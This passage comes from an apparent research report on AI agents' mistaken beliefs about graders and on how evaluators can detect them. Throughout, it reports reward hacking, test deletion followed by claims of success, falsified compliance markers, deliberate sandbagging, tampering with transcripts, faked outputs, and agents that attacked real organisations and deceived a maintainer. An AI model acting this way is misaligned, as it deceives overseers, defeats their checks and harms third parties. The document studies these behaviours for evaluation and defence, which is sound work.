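In the log test, misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent over the same period. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

These figures don't measure how often models were wrong about the grader, because under the study's definition a model can be metagaming whether its belief is right or wrong. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that recognises a test of its behaviour but concludes that the test rewards following every instruction, when it actually rewards refusing dangerous ones. They do not count how often this happened.

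Some of the theories must have been wrong, though, because the model considered a wider range of hypotheses about what each environment rewarded as training went on, and conflicting hypotheses cannot all be correct. This is limited evidence of mistaken beliefs, since a model can consider a hypothesis without believing it.

In another test, the model tried to work out which answer would "maximize final reward". OpenAI had not trained it on these tests, so no training reward depended on its answer. The model was right that somebody would classify its behaviour, but apparently wrong that a reward would depend on it. It may have been using "reward" loosely, since Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that it used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably.

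The model also acted on its theories by searching its environment for a grader it assumed was there. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models looking for files with names like "grader.py". A count of such searches can include both small unrewarded actions, where no such file exists, and what may be the first steps of successful reward hacks, where one does.

Even a plain statement in a chain of thought can be hard to classify. METR noticed that GPT-5 correctly inferred it was in an evaluation, but wrongly attributed the evaluation to Redwood Research. This may not reflect a false belief about who was grading it, because Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the model they studied used "Redwood" for almost anything connected with AI safety or evaluation, and more often than it used "OpenAI". A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Metagaming matters for training,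 evaluation, and oversight* goes further and compares trying to turn a reasoning trace into one coherent story to reading tea leaves.

### Right theories and wrong ones

OpenAI now measures metagaming in its system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's tests and risks. For the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to check the new models' chains of thought for metagaming. GPT-5.6 Sol metagamed slightly more than GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort, and particularly often on impossible coding tasks. It hardly ever metagamed in simulations of ordinary use.

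In one of OpenAI's examples, a model reasons about unit tests during an evaluation that actually measures whether it can write in uppercase. The model is thinking about the wrong grader, or at least the wrong part of the scoring. OpenAI cites this as a case where metagaming may not spoil the result, and doesn't report whether the model wasted effort on the tests.

OpenAI also had its monitor rate, from 0 to 100, how badly metagaming undermined each evaluation. The monitor's instructions give one example of severe damage, in which a model *correctly* guesses the purpose of the test and passes or fails because of that guess. The example suits an evaluator who wants to know which results to trust, but it doesn't cover a model that guesses wrongly and spends an hour on a precaution nobody checks. OpenAI has no separate score for that case.

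Models do sometimes guess correctly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) quotes a model that roughly identified the experiment's purpose. After reading a planted claim about what graders prefer, it wondered whether this was a "trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI".

### Theories that models do not write down

Anthropic looked for theories of the grader inside its models for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Researchers took 50 random tokens from each of a set of coding transcripts from training and applied a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activity into short English descriptions. Claude then judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader, and of what kind. Awareness was "nominal" if the model just registered that a grader existed, and "exploitative" if it considered how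 an action would look to the grader.

Most of the awareness was nominal, and almost none of it appeared in anything the model wrote. Exploitative awareness occurred almost only in environments where Anthropic already considered the AI graders vulnerable to manipulation. Both kinds became more common during training. The researchers analyzed a different version of the model from the released Mythos 5, and they warn that the tool sometimes invents things.

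In one transcript, Mythos 5 found a finished solution to its coding task in the repository's history. The task didn't forbid looking at it. The model matched its own work to that solution, presented the choice as ordinary engineering, and did not mention the source in its report to the user. According to the tool, the model was internally concerned with making its reasoning look like good practice and not just like matching the grader. Anthropic doesn't report whether anything graded how the reasoning looked.

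The model's theory of the grader seems to have been roughly right where Anthropic could test it. When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with grader awareness, the model hedged less about minor decisions, advertised its own good conduct less and declared less often that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour in those environments also fell, so these habits had probably been earning reward, which makes them a mild form of reward hacking. They would become over-compliance if the model kept them up for users when there was no grader, but Anthropic found little grader awareness in transcripts of its own staff using the model.

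The card also describes an AI monitor that searched the model's chains of thought for references to instructions or graders that "did not exist", meaning that the task text didn't mention them. The monitor flagged more episodes as training went on, though far fewer than the internal tool did. These flags aren't a reliable count of false beliefs, because a flagged reference could describe a real rule. Some of the training environments had an AI grader scoring the model's behaviour, and the model may have learned from its rewards what that grader wanted.

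Outside the July case, the closest match in form comes from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions for a training task prohibited macros, Python and scripts. The model used macros anyway, and set a variable called `No_macro_used` to `True` at the top of its script. The variable had no function. Anthropic used a similar tool to read the model's internal activity at that point, and the tool's descriptions referred to a "compliance marker" for potential checkers and to what "the grader likely checks".

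Here the model seems to have had a theory of the grader, and it falsified a record that only a reader of the script would see. The line might have fooled a grader model that skimmed the script, but it did nothing if the grader tested only the finished file, and Anthropic doesn't say which kind of grader it was. Anthropic calls the phenomenon rare and did not test whether the hidden reasoning caused the model to add the line. Falsifying the record also took little effort, only a single line of code and a false statement.

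In a second example from the same model, the instructions stated that most of the reward came from making five failing tests pass, and they forbade the model to modify test files. Its repair broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success. Internal descriptions concerned a grader on about a tenth of the tokens, and some described worry about a penalty for the deletion. Whether that worry was justified depends on the rest of the grading rule, which the model hadn't been told.

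Anthropic caught one false belief by comparing it with the transcript, though the belief wasn't about a grader. Mythos 5 was asked to search a collection of papers exhaustively, but it made one tool call, declared that there was nothing relevant and stopped. The internal descriptions referred to a token budget that was about to run out, while a counter in the transcript showed 2.43 million tokens remaining. The mistake was easy to establish because the transcript contained the true figure, whereas a transcript usually doesn't contain the scoring rule.

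### What counts of cheating leave open

In July 2026, AISI published a study of cheating in its hacking tests. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), the study covered 475 runs for each of five models, and all five tried to cheat.

The published summaries give rates for three of them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Two news digests, which deserve less weight, report 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol (0dev's *UK AI Safety Institute reports cheating behaviors in frontier AI models*) and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview (ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations*). Each model had 475 runs, so these rates correspond to about 67, 60 and 37 runs. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts.

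A cheating attempt doesn't show what a model believes about the grader. The models often wrote nothing about the cheating in their chains of thought, and common methods, such as searching the internet for a solution, require no particular view of how the scoring works. In one of AISI's examples, a configuration error had made a task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, setting off a security alert. AISI doesn't report what the model was looking for, which may have been the answer, the scoring program or a way around the error.

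AISI also reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, to check that cheating has not inflated them. An agent in one of those tests would be right to worry that somebody might read its transcript. The ExploitGym agents had the same worry, and were wrong only because OpenAI's local configuration left out the judge.

METR's scoring raises the possibility of the opposite mistake. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks, which includes more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested on the same agent software, but gave no percentage. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected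 answer.

METR normally counts such runs as failures. If GPT-5.6 Sol expected credit for any answer that passed the tests, it was wrong about the grader, and its cheating gained it nothing whenever METR noticed. That would be the opposite of the July agents' mistake, which was to imagine a process check that didn't exist. The model may instead have known the risk and taken it, since a stuck agent has little to lose. METR reports what the model did and that it reasoned about its evaluation environment, but not what it thought METR would count.

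The choice of scoring rule matters a lot here. METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The 71-hour figure has an uncertainty range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR also believes that the prompts and exact task wording can influence how often a model cheats, so even a precise cheating rate would depend partly on how the test was written.

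### Mistakes about what is real

Two further disclosures from the summer of 2026 involve agents that caused trouble outside their tests, where the possible mistake concerns scope, not scoring.

In August, AISI's *Incident Report* described 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left on GitHub.

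In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

In some runs, the evaluator's misconfigured prompt led these agents to believe, falsely, that no solution existed within the intended scope. That belief was about whether the task was solvable, not about the grader. It explains only part of their behavior, since some agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed.

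It is less clear whether the agents were wrong about what was real. AISI describes the evidence as mixed and cannot say when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world. An agent might disguise its activity from a maintainer because it knew it was out of bounds, or because it thought it was playing an attacker in a simulation. AISI also had not drawn the boundary clearly. Out-Law, quoting the technical report, notes that nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. On the published evidence, the agents were not mistaken about a grader, but they may have been mistaken about reality or have knowingly gone out of bounds.

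Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The models may not have realised the organisations were real, but the break-ins do not show this, because a model that knew could have done the same thing. Neither explanation requires a false belief about scoring.

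### The missing count

The share of runs that contain a harmful mistake about the grader is the product of three quantities: the share of runs in which the agent has a theory of its grader, the share of those theories that are wrong, and the share of wrong theories that lead to a harmful action. Researchers have published estimates of only the first.

For the released o3 on the impossible coding task, that share is at most about 58 percent, counting only reasoning that the monitor caught. If a tenth of the theories were wrong and a tenth of the wrong ones led to a harmful action, the result would be 0.6 percent of runs, or about 15 percent if both shares were a half. The tenths and halves are invented, and no published figure favours one result over the other. The task also provokes such reasoning, so its rate is weak evidence about ordinary work.

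The existing figures are more informative about everyday use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that monitoring and manual review confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 percent of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03 percent of the model's replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These rates are upper limits on how often, in those samples, a model wrote down a false theory that the monitor caught. Some of the theories were presumably true, since OpenAI monitors its internal traffic. The rates exclude theories that the models never wrote down.

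To get the missing count, somebody would have to take the runs in which an agent reveals a theory of the grader, compare each theory with the rule that scored the run, and mark it right, wrong or too vague to judge. They would then look for actions that make sense only under the wrong theories. OpenAI and Anthropic are in the best position to do this because they have both the transcripts and the scoring rules for their own environments.

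Published descriptions of the rules would not be enough, because the rules can change after publication. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card of 26 June describes the ExploitGym judge as part of the scoring, but eleven days later OpenAI restarted its runs without a judge.

The count also depends on what is treated as one case. The July agents shared their theory on a message board, so counting by run could give hundreds of mistaken beliefs, of which perhaps only a few arose independently. The number of runs matters for estimating damage, but estimating how readily models form false theories requires the number of independent origins, which METR did not establish even for July.

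## How can an evaluator detect a mistaken belief about the grader?

An evaluator who suspects that an agent was wrong about its grader needs to compare the actual grading rule, the rule the agent believed in, and how the suspect action (for example, deleting a log file just before submitting an answer) affected the score.

| Did the agent expect the deletion to help its score? | Did it help? | What probably happened |
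|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Reward hacking |
| Yes | No | A mistaken belief about the grader, or a trick that failed against a real check |
| No | Yes | A lucky side effect |
| No | No | A habit, or ordinary tidying |

Only somebody who knows the rule in force can separate the two explanations in the second row.

### Write down the rule in force

The easiest step comes before any run starts. The evaluator writes down what produces the score, what inputs it uses, who may change the score afterwards and what instructions the agent gets about scoring, then notes every difference from the published protocol.

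For the July runs, this record could have been three lines: the ExploitGym paper required a flag and a judge's approval; the instructions warned that other approaches would fail; and OpenAI's grader required only the flag. Anyone who compared those lines on 7 July would have had good reason to expect some agents to believe, wrongly, that a judge would assess their work.

The record should cover later reviews, such as AISI's manual reading of transcripts, because they can make an agent's worry correct. It should also have a date, because OpenAI's own description of ExploitGym's scoring was outdated within two weeks.

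This step shows which beliefs would be false, but not whether any agent held them.

### Search the reasoning for claims about grading

Next, the evaluator searches the chains of thought for claims about grading, checks each one against the written rule, and marks it true, false or unsettled. In July, one agent considered planting a false log in its container because the "scorer may prioritize it". That claim was false, since no grader read any log. Another agent wrote of its final submission, "Usually final terminates", which was true, as METR describes agents shutting down after submitting. The claim that a judge would have ignored log files inside the container is unsettled, because there was no judge to test it on.

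It also helps to note how sure the agent seemed and what it did next. An agent that lists five possible graders and acts on none of them has not shown a false belief, even if four of the five are wrong.

Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts this closely, so evaluators use AI classifiers, which make mistakes in both directions. Suppose a classifier flags 12 percent of runs as containing a false claim about the grader. From a sample that people have labelled by hand, the evaluator estimates the classifier's sensitivity (the share of real cases that it flags) at 0.80 and its specificity (the share of other runs that it correctly leaves alone) at 0.95. These numbers are invented. If p is the true rate, the classifier should flag

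0.80p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.12

of all runs, which gives

p = (0.12 − 0.05)/0.75 ≈ 0.093,

or about 9 percent. In 1,000 runs, about 93 would contain a false claim, and the classifier would catch 75 of them. It would also flag 45 of the other 907, so more than a third of its 120 flags would be wrong.

The estimate depends heavily on the specificity. At 0.90 the true rate would be about 3 percent, and at 0.99 about 14 percent. If the evaluator got 0.95 from only 100 hand-labelled runs that contained no false claim, the specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.98, and the true rate anywhere from about 1 to 13 percent. With 1,000 such runs, the range for the true rate narrows to about 7 to 11 percent.

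When a behaviour is rare, many of a classifier's hits will be wrong even if the classifier is very specific. METR used a classifier to search its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans, and only three to six of the ten hits were real. If each hit came from a different transcript, the classifier's specificity was still above 99 percent.

The formula can't repair a vague definition, which is part of the reason why METR's estimates of interest in tampering varied so widely.

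### How METR and Redwood found the July belief

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.

On their second visit, the investigators tested how complete this set was. They drew 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

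OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for the board's address. The investigators already had some of these, and the new ones brought the total to about 1,300. When the investigators repeated their test, in 93 cases out of 100 they found the exact point at which an agent had written the message, and in six more they identified a likely author.

The fuller set changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had successfully faked command outputs, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

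Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. The investigators ran twelve searches. In each, Sol read every transcript in sections, listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators checked selected passages themselves.

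The twelve searches were for behaviour such as tampering with transcripts, evading security checks and helping other agents, not for false beliefs about the grader. The investigators found the mistaken belief because agents gave it as their reason for tampering and because, as the investigators understood it, OpenAI had not run the check the agents feared. METR therefore has good evidence that the belief existed and shaped the board's projects, but does not know how many agents held it.

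The transcripts also came from agents that had used the board or taken part in the intrusion, so they can't show how common the belief was among the tens of thousands of other agents OpenAI launched that week.

### Errors, redactions and objections

The investigators caught several mistakes by their AI readers. One missed a lot of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for faked outputs missed those of PHASEONE10841, one of the most important agents on the board.

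Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. This is especially dangerous when looking for false beliefs, because a reader who adopts the agent's viewpoint may repeat its claim about a strict judge as a fact about the test.

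OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information. It allowed METR to publish 30 of the more than 100 verbatim passages of reasoning in the private version of the report. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the places where it was unsure what the agent had meant. Outsiders can therefore check only some of METR's interpretations. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the report points out. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

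Critics objected that the team was too small and its remit too narrow, since it was limited to seven agreed questions and had no access to the model behind about 95 percent of the activity. Without that model, the investigators could not change one condition at a time and see what happened. Some critics refused to call the report independent because OpenAI could redact it and would decide whether to invite METR back. Others thought it unacceptable to rely on Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR partly shares this last concern because, although it did not notice Sol lying, it is not confident that it would have noticed.

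In the investigators' defence, OpenAI let them return twice for more data, and they could not have read so much text in six days without AI help.

The objections only slightly weaken the finding that the agents held a false belief, because OpenAI has confirmed that its grader did not check how an agent got its flag, and the agents described the strict judge in their own words. The objections weaken the estimates of how many agents had each motive much more, because those estimates rest on Sol's labels. A second reader from another developer, like the second judge in the ExploitGym paper, would have helped check the labels.

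### When the reasoning is incomplete

Searching a model's chains of thought reveals only the beliefs it writes down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that, in tests that tempted two snapshots of o3 to please a grader, the model reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. So in at least 7 percent of transcripts, the model acted on some idea of the grader without stating it. Even when a model does write about the grader, its reasoning often doesn't lead clearly to its next action.

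Newer models may also write down less of their reasoning, or write it in a form that is harder to read. Much of the July reasoning was already clipped and full of private labels, and the investigators found it difficult to interpret without a lot of context.

The correction for classifier error cannot account for unstated beliefs, because the people who label the sample read the same text as the classifier. If a new model held just as many mistaken beliefs about the grader but wrote down half as many, the corrected rate would still fall by half.

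July was probably an easy case in this respect, because the agents wrote openly about deceiving the judge. An agent that expected the judge to read its reasoning would have had a motive to leave its theory about the judge out of that reasoning. An evaluator would then have seen the agent altering records for no apparent purpose.

If an agent writes a claim about the grader and then spends substantial time or effort acting on it, that is fairly strong evidence that the agent believes the claim. The absence of a written claim is only weak evidence that the agent had no such belief.

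### Remove the action and score the run again

An evaluator can rescore a finished run without relying on the agent's reasoning, by undoing the suspect action and giving the result to the same grader. In the earlier date-repair example, the evaluator would restore the original commit log and run the twelve unit tests again. If the run passes with either log, rewriting the log was not rewarded.

With unit tests, one rescoring is usually enough, but a model grader can give different verdicts on the same run. If it passes a run 80 percent of the time whether or not the log has been rewritten, scoring each version once will produce different verdicts 32 percent of the time by chance. So the evaluator has to score both versions repeatedly and compare the averages.

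The method works best on actions taken shortly before submission. If the agent did something suspicious on the first day of a three-day run, its later work may depend on that action. The evaluator would then have to rerun the agent several times from that point with the action blocked, and compare the average score with the original score.

Rescoring can also show what an agent lost by withholding an answer. OpenAI could look at every July run in which a calculated flag appeared but the agent never submitted it, and check whether the flag was correct. This would count the agents that had a passing answer but did not submit it, a number METR does not report. It would require no new runs if OpenAI kept the correct flags.

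The same method would suit a case from Anthropic. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Anthropic described a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic could score the solution the model withheld under all the checks that were in place. If it passed with a higher score, the model gave up points to satisfy a reviewer who did not exist. If a reviewer would have rejected it, the model's caution was justified.

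If an agent's work leaves its score unchanged, that alone does not show that the agent had a mistaken belief about the grader. For example, the agent may have added a helpful comment to a program for the user, even though the comment does not affect the score.

### Change the stated rule and run the test again

To find out whether a belief caused an action, the evaluator can change what new agents learn about the grader without changing the grader itself. For ExploitGym, the main likely sources of the belief are the paper and the warning in the instructions. A good design would use four groups of agents: one with both, one with only the paper, one with only the warning and one with neither. If belief in a judge causes the tampering, agents with less reason to expect a judge should tamper less. Comparing the groups would also show how much the paper and the warning each contributed, which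 the July transcripts don't show.

If 20 percent of agents tamper in one group and 10 percent in another, the evaluator needs about 200 runs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. Four groups would take 800 runs, far fewer than the tens of thousands OpenAI launched in July.

The agents would have to be unable to communicate. If they shared a message board, one agent's theory could spread through the group, and 200 runs would provide little more evidence than one. Withholding the paper works only if the model did not learn its contents in training.

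The evaluator could tell a fifth group plainly that the grader compares flags and reads nothing else. However, Højmark and colleagues think such experiments can sometimes detect reward-seeking but cannot measure it reliably, because models may distrust claims in their prompts. When they told GPT-5.5 that a grader and its users favored different styles of code, it treated the contrast as a test and wrote what the users favored. A large fall in tampering would therefore be easier to interpret than continued tampering, which might come from habit or from distrust of the statement.

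### A controlled test with planted beliefs

To avoid this distrust, Højmark and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents containing the claims about graders, instead of putting the claims in the prompt. They then measured how closely the models' behaviour followed the claims.

Planting a single belief would not have been enough, because a model may infer what one party wants from what another prefers. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would endorse the law, and began to write comprehensions.

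The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite claims. In one set of documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other, the preferences are swapped. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions,

grader gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions).

The gap is positive if a model follows the grader, negative if it follows users, and close to zero if it follows neither.

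*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes the full design. Besides the grader and users, the documents covered OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation, which served as a control. The disputes concerned three matters of coding style with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or stopping at once. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens. The documents described what each party wanted but never how an AI model behaved, so a model could not just imitate what it had read.

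The researchers first tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap always favoured the party the model had been trained to please. For the grader-pleasing model, the gap against users was 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, which had to overcome an existing lean towards the grader. This is plausible, but an evaluator with an unfamiliar model could not tell such a result from a real preference.

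**The effect of reinforcement learning.** The researchers took four snapshots from o3's capabilities training and retrained 36 copies of each. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gaps in the grader's favour grew from the earliest snapshot to the latest, while the gaps between the other parties changed little. Training apparently made the model more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to authority in general.

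In another experiment, the documents put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to do its work.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise after reading that graders reward finishing the task | Broke its promise after reading that graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

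Each figure comes from about 300 runs. The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, and a test where the model could falsify reports to a regulator showed the same pattern.

The late snapshot had broken its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any documents. Telling it that graders reward finishing the task therefore changed little, perhaps because it already assumed so. Nearly all of the gap came from the copy that read the opposite. The early snapshot broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents, and the researchers suspect this is because the documents made honesty more prominent in general.

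Redwood Research supplied two open models that it had trained to cheat on coding tests. In the experiment with comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points compared with 2. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the training had affected Kimi less deeply.

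The researchers deliberately planted false beliefs about what graders reward. One late snapshot used single quotation marks throughout a program because it "knew" that OpenAI's graders rewarded them. The effect was small and harmless, but the experiment shows that a false belief about a grader can change what a model does, and that o3 became more susceptible as its training went on. It can't show which false beliefs a model already holds.

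The researchers mention mistaken models only in a footnote, where they argue that any model can misjudge its target and that further training usually reduces such errors.

A gap near zero is hard to interpret because the method may have failed. The researchers revised their documents and training procedure many times before it worked reliably, and models that could state a planted claim when asked did not always recall it during complex tasks. The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short tasks. The test also requires retraining the model, which most outside evaluators of closed models cannot do.

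In a discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one reader wondered whether the method works partly because developers don't yet use it in training, so models haven't learned to distrust the documents used to plant beliefs. The researchers similarly worry that a more capable model might notice the planted belief and hide its real preferences.

### Ask the model what it thinks is scored

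Asking an agent whether a judge exists is easy, but the question may lead an agent that had never thought about a judge to suspect there is one. It is safer to let the run finish and then ask a copy of the agent that has the same transcript in its context.

A model may also aim its answer to a question about scoring at a grader. Such a question is an obvious sign of a test, and OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment evaluation results. In one example that *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reproduces, a model decides that it should side with users because graders will reward that answer.

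*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes an extreme case, in which a model about to enter alignment training responded to almost any question that touched on reward with very long reasoning about the test's real purpose. The model speculated, in several layers, about what the researchers wanted it to think they wanted, until its reasoning allowed "nearly any interpretation".

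An evaluator who asks anyway should ask for a probability, because an agent that truthfully answers "probably not" may still be unsure enough to hide how it got its flag. It also helps to ask about parts of the scoring that the instructions state clearly. If the agent gets those wrong, its other answers about the scoring deserve little weight.

### Look for beliefs that the model does not state

Developers can also look for signs of a belief in a model's internal activity. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites two results that Anthropic published in 2026. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, researchers used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read internal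 activity, and found that the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to cheat in. This difference grew during training.

Neither result identifies a false belief, because a model in training is usually right to think it has a grader. To find one, an evaluator needs to know what the model expects the grader to do. The tool that Anthropic used on Mythos 5 can give descriptions this specific, though it is not always reliable.

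Planting known beliefs in copies of a model might help researchers detect a mistaken belief in the original. They could train one copy to expect a judge that reads transcripts and another to expect a simple comparison of flags, then build a probe that distinguishes the two. They could apply the probe to the original model while it works on ExploitGym. The probe might detect an irrelevant difference between the two sets of training documents, so the researchers would also need to suppress the pattern it found and check whether the model tampers less.

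Such work requires access to the model's internals. For the July agents, OpenAI would have to decrypt the research model and feed the saved transcripts back through it. This would approximately recreate the model's internal activity at each step, without requiring tools or a network connection.

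## Can clearer rules prevent it, and at what cost?

If OpenAI had told the ExploitGym agents in July 2026 that nothing would check how they got their flags, they could have inflated the score by submitting the flags they had calculated. Their false belief that a judge would check kept many of them from doing this, but it also gave them a reason to tamper with records and attack Hugging Face.

An evaluator in this position risks a false score by correcting the agent's mistaken belief, but a false score does far less harm than the work the agent may do if it keeps that belief.

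### Should evaluators let agents believe in a check?

An announced check can deter cheating even if nobody spends the time or money to run it. In July this partly worked, since many agents that had a passing flag were still looking days later for a way to disguise how they got it. Protecting the score also mattered because OpenAI uses ExploitGym to decide which safeguards a model needs. If calculated flags had counted, the model would have received credit for attacks it never built, and OpenAI might then have restricted it more than necessary. OpenAI would also have struggled to tell whether the next model was better, because both could have scored close to 100 percent.

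A shoplifter who sees a camera can leave without stealing, but an ExploitGym agent with an impossible task could not pass honestly, and METR describes no way for it to report the fault. The agents believed a judge would catch open cheating but might miss concealed cheating, so they put their effort into hiding it.

The two outcomes also harm different companies. A false score harms OpenAI, which can discard it and run the test again, while the attack harmed Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in a test.

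OpenAI would probably have noticed the false score anyway. If a new model passed most of the 198 tasks that OpenAI says no model had solved before, reading a few transcripts would show whether it had cheated or was far more capable than earlier models.

A bluff also becomes less effective over time. OpenAI and METR have now disclosed that July's grader did not check the agents' methods. Later models may learn this in training or find it online, which would give them reason to doubt such warnings, including true ones.

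So the bluff, which may have been accidental, did more harm than good in July. But believing in a judge doesn't by itself lead agents to attack another company. Doan and Anderson report in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that Jingxuan He, one of ExploitGym's developers, said models had cheated on the test before but had stayed within the sandbox and the repositories provided. The agents in Wang and colleagues' experiments faced a real judge, but most had only two hours, and a proxy blocked nearly all of the internet. The July agents had days to work, a message board and a way onto the internet.

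### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave coding agents tasks that they could pass only by cheating, then varied the instructions. They started from LiveCodeBench, which has short algorithmic problems, and SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs real software. Each task has a written specification and unit tests. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests to contradict the specification in one of two ways:

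- In the one-off version, it changed the expected result of a single test. If a function should return 4 for an input of 2, the test might now require 5.
- In the conflicting version, it kept the original test and added another with a different result, so the function would have to return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

The researchers checked the SWE-bench tasks by running the altered tests on the known correct repair and on the unrepaired program, both of which should fail. They discarded the tasks where either one passed (8.8 percent of the one-off versions and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones), which left 349 tasks in each version. They also made 103 tasks in each version from LiveCodeBench, but did not run this check on them because LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions.

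Agents could read and edit the tests and submit repeatedly, with feedback on which tests had failed. The researchers told them to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test. An honest agent therefore scores zero, and the share of tasks that an agent passes is its cheating rate.

GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50 percent and o3 49 percent. More capable models generally cheated more, although Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, which the researchers had forbidden. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that recognised a particular test and returned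 the expected answer.

Zhong and colleagues compared four sets of instructions on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. In the loosest, they asked the agent to implement the specification and pass all the tests. In the strictest, they told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to shape its code to pass. Scores on the original, solvable tasks did not differ significantly across the four sets.

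| Conflicting tasks | What the agent received | GPT-5 cheating rate | o3 cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Loose instructions | Up to 92% | Over 85% |
| LiveCodeBench | Strictest instructions | 1% | 33% |
| SWE-bench | Strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| SWE-bench | Strict instructions and an option to stop | 9% | 12% |

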